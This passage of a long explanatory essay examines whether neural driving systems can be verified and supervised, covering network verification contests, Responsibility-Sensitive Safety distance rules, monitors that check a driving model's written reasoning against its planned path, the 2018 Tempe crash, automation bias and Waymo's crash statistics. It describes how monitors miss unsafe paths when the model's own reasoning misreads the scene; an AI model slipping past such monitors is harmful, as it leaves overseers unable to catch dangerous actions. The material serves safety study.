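"The other aircraft is directly ahead" translates into a range of angles, but "there is a pedestrian ahead" would have to translate into a set of camera images, each made up of thousands or millions of brightness values. Nobody knows how to define that set, and a formula that did so correctly would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. It would have to include images of people in raincoats, in wheelchairs or half hidden by a van, and exclude images where the only pedestrian is on a poster.

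Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower. They take one picture x that the network labels correctly and consider every picture x′ whose brightness values all lie within a small distance δ of the original:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i

The program then tries to prove that all of these pictures get the same label. A proof rules out some faults, but it covers only pictures that look alike to a person, not a different pedestrian or the same one a second later.

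In the annual competition for verification tools, the ranges tested can be very narrow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one test in which a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 20 metres per second covers that in half a millionth of a second. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that the movement did not change the label in 94 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in five.

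One of the competition's tests gets around the missing definition with a second network that generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The range then consists of five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, and the network under test must estimate the distance correctly. Three tools settled all 21 cases, proving that the condition held in nine and finding counterexamples in 12. But these proofs cover only the pictures that the second network can generate, so they don't apply to an overturned lorry if it can't generate one.

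### What verification tools can handle

The tools have improved greatly since 2017. In the 2025 competition, three of them settled all 186 checks of the aircraft networks within a limit of 116 seconds each. Some of these had originally taken days or never finished. The tools can also check more types of network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models, among those that the tool α,β-CROWN supports.

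How much a tool can prove still depends heavily on the size of the network and the width of the input range. A 2025 test used two image-recognition transformers that its designers had deliberately kept small, at under 80,000 weights each. The designers had also removed the easiest cases and those with known counterexamples. The best tool proved only 125 of 200 cases within the limit of 100 seconds per case, even though each brightness value could change by no more than 1/255 of the full scale. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases for an image network with 138 million weights, but some of those cases allowed only a single pixel to change, and Alpamayo 1.5 is far larger, with about 10 billion weights.

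The tools can also be wrong. In one of the 2025 tests, all 50 conditions were false by design, with counterexamples that were hard to find. The tool NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the conditions as proved, and another tool, CORA, wrongly reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require tools to produce proofs that other software can check, as happens with Lean.

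### Rules for a safe distance

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and limit what the car may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accepted that no car can avoid every accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if another car swerves into it. RSS aims to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

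For the first rule, the car behind must keep at least this distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b_r, and that the front car never brakes harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

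Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds and the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- Braking to a stop takes it another 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres.
- The front car stops after 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

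The required distance is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. The front car brakes harder, so the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped, and if they don't touch then, they don't touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole drive, showing that a car will never hit the one in front as long as it responds properly every time the gap becomes too small.

Other researchers have developed the mathematics further. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, presents it as a theorem that a car following the rules avoids collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, formalised the model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that cars following it do not collide in the lengthwise direction.

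The theorem depends on its assumptions about other drivers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres, and the car behind needs a gap of 45.4 metres to avoid hitting it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove the risk of underestimating its braking, but it would raise the required gap to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to choose the assumed values.

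A program can compare any planned path with the distance that RSS requires and make the car brake if necessary, even if the planner is a network that nobody understands. The layer of explicit rules that Horrocks proposes would work similarly. The emergency braking system in the CW-Net tests also stopped the car for a cyclist without any explanation from the planner.

However, the formula needs the position and speed of the car in front, and these usually come from a neural network. If either is wrong, the program can approve a dangerous path even though it calculates correctly. Suppose the network misses a car 30 metres ahead, and the next car it detects is 100 metres ahead. The program compares 100 metres with the required 40.4 and approves the path. Or suppose the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s but the network reports 20. The program still requires 40.4 metres, when the correct figure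 is 59.1.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input is a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system while it runs. It is meant to raise an alarm when camera images differ from those the system was trained on. One such detector, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder is trained on ordinary driving, so it rebuilds ordinary images well, and a large error suggests that an image is unusual.

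Yu and colleagues adapted SelfOracle to a simulator and trained it on 125,969 images. They set the alarm level so that about 5% of ordinary images should exceed it. They tried it on 100 paths planned by Alpamayo 1.5. Human judges had labelled nine of these paths unsafe. One version flagged three of the nine unsafe paths and 16 of the 91 safe ones. A more elaborate version flagged three safe paths and none of the unsafe ones.

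The result may not apply to better detectors, and Yu and colleagues call SelfOracle a simple reference point. But an unusual image is not necessarily dangerous, and a car can plan a bad path on a road that looks normal. Even the correct alarms may be partly due to the simulator, whose images become distorted when the car strays from the recorded route, as they do in PilotNet's simulator. A real camera would not provide this clue.

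The team also tried a simple version of the two-second rule, which raises an alarm if any other road user is within the area the car could reach in the next two seconds. It flagged four of the nine unsafe paths and 33 of the safe ones.

### Comparing the path with the stated reason

Yu and colleagues' main idea was to use the model's written reasoning as a specification. If Alpamayo 1.5 writes that it will stop and then plans a path through the junction, a monitor can detect the contradiction without determining whether the reasoning or the path is right. This check could work even if the reasoning did not cause the path.

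A specification has to be sound, so the researchers first examined 150 statements. They released these with the matching paths as a dataset called DriveAlignBench. Judges who had not seen the paths counted a statement as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported it. Fifty statements failed, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Seven proposed something unsafe and six gave a reason that did not support the manoeuvre, with some statements failing on two counts. The statements were most reliable in routine driving. Of the 52 about following another car, 40 passed, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

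The judges then compared the 100 reliable statements with the planned paths:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path does not match the statement | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path matches the statement | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

About 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others, so a mismatch is a warning sign. But a perfect mismatch detector would raise 26 alarms, only seven of them for unsafe paths, and would miss the two unsafe paths that matched their statements. These counts are small, and a single judge labelled most of the cases.

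Yu and colleagues built three kinds of monitor. The simplest converts the statement and the path into standard labels, such as "turn left", and checks that they agree. The other two give the statement and the path to an AI model, which rates how well they match. One of these describes the path using only the car's positions and speeds, while the other adds the lane's position from a detailed map. The table shows the results for the 100 reliable statements. F1 combines the share of mismatches that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

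| Monitor and AI model | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False mismatch alarms (of 74) | F1 | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard labels | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 2 | 20 |
| Path only, Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 6 | 44 |
| Path only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 5 | 30 |
| Path only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | 5 | 28 |
| Path only, Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 6 | 43 |
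| Path and lane, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 7 | 32 |
| Path and lane, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 7 | 21 |
| Path and lane, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 |
| Path and lane, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 |

Lane information improved the F1 score of every AI model, mainly by reducing false alarms on bends. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Within the lane, the car had moved left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The team also adapted the instructions and examples to the new information, so the lane position may not account for the whole improvement.

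With lane information, Claude Opus 5.5 raised 25 alarms, seven of them for unsafe paths. A perfect mismatch detector would achieve almost the same result, so a better one would do little more for safety. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, only ten contradicted their statements. The monitors that used AI models flagged between seven and ten of the 15, and lane information made no clear difference.

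The false alarms would be a serious problem in a moving car. Alpamayo 1.5 plans a new path ten times a second, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 20% of the safe paths, which would mean roughly two false alarms a second in scenes like these. Ordinary driving would probably cause fewer, since the team chose the scenes for variety. For the smallest AI model, Qwen3.5-4B, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%.

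Most of the monitors were also too slow. DeepSeek typically took 3.75 seconds when given lane information, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 75 metres in that time. Jev took about a tenth of a second, but it had the lowest F1 score of the four AI models. The team did not time Claude Opus 5.5. They ran all the monitors on recorded cases, so it is unknown whether braking or alerting a person in response to the alarms would make driving safer.

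### Errors that the checker shares

A monitor that relies on the driving model's own statement can miss an unsafe path when the model misreads the scene. If Alpamayo 1.5 writes that the lane is clear and plans to drive on, the statement and the path agree even if someone is in the road. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by having people remove the unreliable statements first, which nobody can do in a moving car. Of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150, eight came with an unreliable statement. A monitor that uses lane information also depends on the map, which may be wrong where roadworks have moved the lanes.

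Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' answer to perception errors is to have at least two independent systems detect every object. They aim for no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours of driving. If the systems really fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of the two separate chances:

(1 / 32,000) × (1 / 32,000) ≈ 1 / 1,000,000,000

Each system then needs to miss a critical object no more than about once in 32,000 hours. The team therefore thinks that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of a billion, would be enough to validate the sensing. But the calculation fails if something affects both systems at once. If dense fog makes both miss a critical object once in a million hours, the combined failure rate is already a thousand times too high, however well they work in clear weather.

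Two camera networks trained on the same recordings would probably fail in many of the same situations. A different type of sensor should help more, but only if the check uses its data separately. TransFuser++ combined cameras with lidar and still could not handle the wall across the road in *Fail2Drive*. A simple rule that used the lidar distances alone might have stopped the car.

A check can also miss an error because nobody wrote a rule against it. RSS covers collisions and right of way, but the automated car that entered the taped-off crime scene in Harlesden could have kept a safe distance from everyone there.

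## Can a person supervise the system while it runs?

Automatic checks can miss dangers, so companies that test automated cars have put a person behind the wheel who can take over. To prevent a crash, that person has to complete five steps in time. Only some of these steps take longer because the person can't interpret the network.

| Step | What the person has to do | Effect of an opaque system |
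|---|---|---|
| Attend | Watch the road and the car | Small; boredom and the car's past reliability matter more |
| Notice | See that something may be wrong | Moderate; an error may have no outward sign until the car moves, or fails to brake |
| Understand | Work out whether the car has detected the hazard and will respond | Large |
| Decide | Take over or leave the car alone | Large, because the decision depends on that understanding |
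| Act | Steer or brake | None directly; practice matters more |

Drivers know whether they are about to brake, but a person supervising a self-driving car doesn't know whether the car will brake for a cyclist ahead. Waiting to find out uses up the time left for braking. The supervisor could avoid the wait by taking over whenever in doubt, but would then be doing much of the driving.

### The time budget

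At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 90 metres in three seconds. It then still has to stop. If the five steps take t seconds and the car brakes at b, the distance it needs from speed v is

distance = v × t + v² / 2b

With t = 3 s and firm braking of 8 m/s², this comes to 90 + 56, or about 146 metres. Every further second spent trying to understand the car adds 30 metres.

Three seconds is a realistic time for a simple takeover. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives timings for one safety driver on one night. When an alarm told her that the system was switching itself off, she took control three seconds later. About 19 minutes later, she looked up from her phone and saw a pedestrian in front of the car. She began to steer about one second after looking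 up and braked after about 1.7 seconds, too late to avoid the collision.

One person's reactions can't establish a typical takeover time, but they show what a measured reaction time leaves out. Her quickest response was to swerve away from someone directly ahead, which required no understanding of the software. She had also been looking elsewhere for five seconds before she reacted, and in practice those seconds count as part of the takeover.

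### The crash in Tempe

The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing a Volvo SUV with its own experimental driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 metres per second) when the system detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system never identified her as a pedestrian.

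| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
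| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible |

Two design choices explain the wrong predictions. Every time the system changed its classification of the object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. The system also assigned each type of object a likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. Uber's engineers had not included the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although the company's training prepared safety drivers for jaywalkers.

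When the system detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It expected the safety driver to step in, but no alarm alerted her when the delay began. At that moment the car was, by a simple calculation, about 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 metres. At the 9 m/s² that police found the car could reach, it would have taken about 21 metres, if the brakes had responded instantly. The software was designed not to brake hard if that would only soften a collision, so after the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

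The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak regulation of testing.

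Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras facing the drivers. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

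The crash is weak evidence that opacity makes supervision fail. The system was modular, and its records let investigators follow its conclusions almost from one tenth of a second to the next. The safety driver could not see those conclusions, because her tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. But she was watching her phone, so a better display would not have helped. Opacity would have mattered more to an attentive driver, who would have seen Herzberg and had to guess whether the car was about to brake.

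### The hardest moments and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of arrangement, drawing mainly on experience with chemical plants and similar processes. She observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. An operator who used to run the plant now watches it and takes over only when something has gone wrong. The job demands the most skill at that point, but skill fades without use. Bainbridge feared that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

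A supervisor also needs to know the present situation. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to prepare this way and must act on very little information.

Staying attentive is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The driver in the Tempe crash was streaming video throughout the trip, so that limit does not explain the crash. The system's reliability probably matters more. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make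 its supervisor more likely to miss a failure. The NTSB had already found that overreliance on automation contributed to the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the computer makes better decisions than the person supervising it. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, and Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She was writing about computers whose rules people had specified in full. The supervisor of a neural network does not even have such rules to check its decisions against.

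If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, it must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Developers of driving networks would recognise this trade-off. She also recommended regular spells of manual control, practice on simulators, and systems that fail obviously instead of masking a growing fault. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

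### When people follow wrong advice

Some supervisors assess a machine's recommendation instead of watching it act. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such recommendations without enough scrutiny. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this bias in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they judged a partly hidden aircraft after seeing it for seven or ten seconds.

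In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers estimated that the chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

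However, switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 53% correct in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, so it was reasonable for them to follow an aid described as extensively tested. The curve is therefore a clearer measure of how much people relied on the AI than of bias.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked separately at wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer from the picture. After adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3% of the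 time and the public 18.2%.

Training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a single American institution in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public sample, and adjusting for practice scores may not completely remove this advantage.

People can also err by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overruled a computer system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In their experiment, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. According to the paper, they cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals of 1,592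 and 516 rounds almost match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. If all those rounds were counted, many of the people recorded as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

The experiments also did not test the kind of error made in Tempe, where the supervisor failed to act because no alarm had sounded. Every participant studied the aircraft before receiving advice, so none could make a mistake by failing to look. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

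### Do explanations help?

An explanation should help a supervisor who loses time working out what a machine is doing, but it could also make bad advice more persuasive. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. A few studies found bias among experts doing realistic tasks, but the evidence was much weaker.

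Some of the bias in the research may therefore come from participants who had little reason to check the AI's answer. This is more encouraging for hospitals and engineering teams, where experts have time to look at a case, than for a safety driver, who has a strong reason to check but only seconds to do it.

The kind of explanation matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the best designs make people think critically about a system's output and check it independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

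CW-Net, which was tested at Motional, displayed driving concepts that the safety driver could check by looking at the road. This helped the driver anticipate what the car would do next time, but the driver had been able to watch the car repeat its behaviour. In an emergency at 30 metres per second, the car travels 30 metres for every second the driver spends reading a display. The written reasoning of a VLA is harder to use in this way, since Alpamayo R1's reasoning was worded just as confidently when its images were corrupted.

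### Remote assistance

Driverless taxis have no safety driver, but their operators employ people who help remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how this works. Most said that the car sends a request for help and a person gives advice.

Motional's letter to the senator gives the most detail. When a car meets something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it normally stops or slows to a very low speed, then sends a remote worker a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The worker sees data from the car's outside cameras and sensors but cannot see inside the car. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage, and can sometimes tell the car to move or stop, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The car checks its surroundings again before acting and does not proceed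 if it detects a danger.

Other companies set similar limits. May Mobility's staff can approve manoeuvres outside the car's normal permitted behaviour. At the trucking company Aurora, remote workers can advise on problems such as an unusual road closure. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla allows more direct control, and its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but the company told Markey that they had done so only in training, Reuters reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

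Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one worker for about 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so they could spend less than two minutes on each ride even if they did nothing else. They respond to requests, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo does not claim that they watch the cars continuously.

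Transmission delay would make remote control difficult in an emergency in any case. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. At the longer delay, sending a picture to the worker and a reply back to the car takes half a second, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres. The worker's reaction time adds to the delay.

Outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on this help, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers step in. Markey's office also found no federal standards for remote assistance. The office doubts the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice, because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

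### Supervision that does not have to be fast

Remote assistance avoids the three-second problem by giving people only decisions that can wait. In 1983, Bainbridge thought a person could safely take over a process that can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought people should not build the process. A taxi that has stopped in front of a confusing set of cones can wait for a person, but one that is about to hit someone needs an automatic response.

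This arrangement is weak because the car has to recognise that it needs help. In Tempe, the system reported no fault. Each time its classification of an object changed, it treated the object as new instead of treating the change as a sign that its classification was unreliable. A remote worker waiting for a request would not have received one in time. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in a fast lane or in the path of an ambulance.

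People can also supervise a whole fleet by studying its mistakes afterwards. Motional says in its letter that it uses plans reviewed by its remote workers as training data for all its cars. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions involved getting round unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 only about 6% did. Motional gave shares and not totals, so the figures don't show whether its cars need help less often, but they do suggest that people's slow answers can gradually remove a type of problem.

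Uber made larger changes after Tempe. Its revised software could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object. Uber phased out the one-second delay and let the system brake hard to soften a collision. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active, put a second person back in each car and began monitoring the drivers' attention in real time. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported.

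Engineers could therefore use one investigation to correct every car in the fleet, which no safety driver can do. But the investigation began only after someone had died, and until the engineers corrected the software, every car running it had the same fault. The repair was also easier because the Tempe system recorded its classifications and predictions in terms that engineers could read. With an end-to-end driving model, they might have had to find the cause by experiment, as the PilotNet team did.

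## Is a good safety record enough without explanation?

Uber's engineers could repair the Tempe software because they could read its records. Many supporters of driverless cars doubt that this kind of explanation is necessary. They argue that if a system harms fewer people than human drivers do, the reasons for its actions hardly matter, and that keeping it off the road until someone can explain them will lead to more deaths. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people have expected automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of American deaths a year. Waymo cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent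 more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
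|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

The improvement varies with the kind of collision. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these made up nearly half of its injury crashes.

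The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of traffic volume in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

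The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested whether newer vehicles explain the difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

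Waymo's researchers have also published the comparison for the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal, as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes over that distance at 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The reduction has stayed about as large while the mileage has nearly quintupled.

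### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers first had to pick out the crashes that were comparable with those of human drivers. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which an automated system was driving on a public road. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

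Over about 50 million miles, that amounts to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the difference at 68%, and at 81% for injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This probably explains why front-to-rear crashes make up so many of the remaining crashes.

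The results differed greatly between cities. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash, and Waymo's also depends on a very high benchmark for human drivers there, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles.

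The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, during the study period. Its cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo answers the second point by saying that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

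The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. A fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

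These results apply to one company. Other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Armed forces publish nothing comparable for autonomous weapons.

### What miles can show about deaths

Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

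e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is therefore

r ≈ 3 / n

Kalra and Paddock used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher. If its true rate were higher, there would be at least one death over that distance more than 95% of the time.

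By 2024 the American rate was about 1.2, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven further than that, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit and killed the rider. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. Each death raises the upper bound:

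| Deaths | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to match a human rate of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 646 million |

Two deaths in that many miles do not rule out a death rate nearly twice the human one. Adie Tomer, a transport researcher at the Brookings Institution, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that automated vehicles' fatality rate is "already much lower", but Waymo itself states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. A lower death rate is still likely, because the fleet has had so few serious crashes. The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it includes rural roads and freeways, which Waymo has hardly used.

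### New software and old miles

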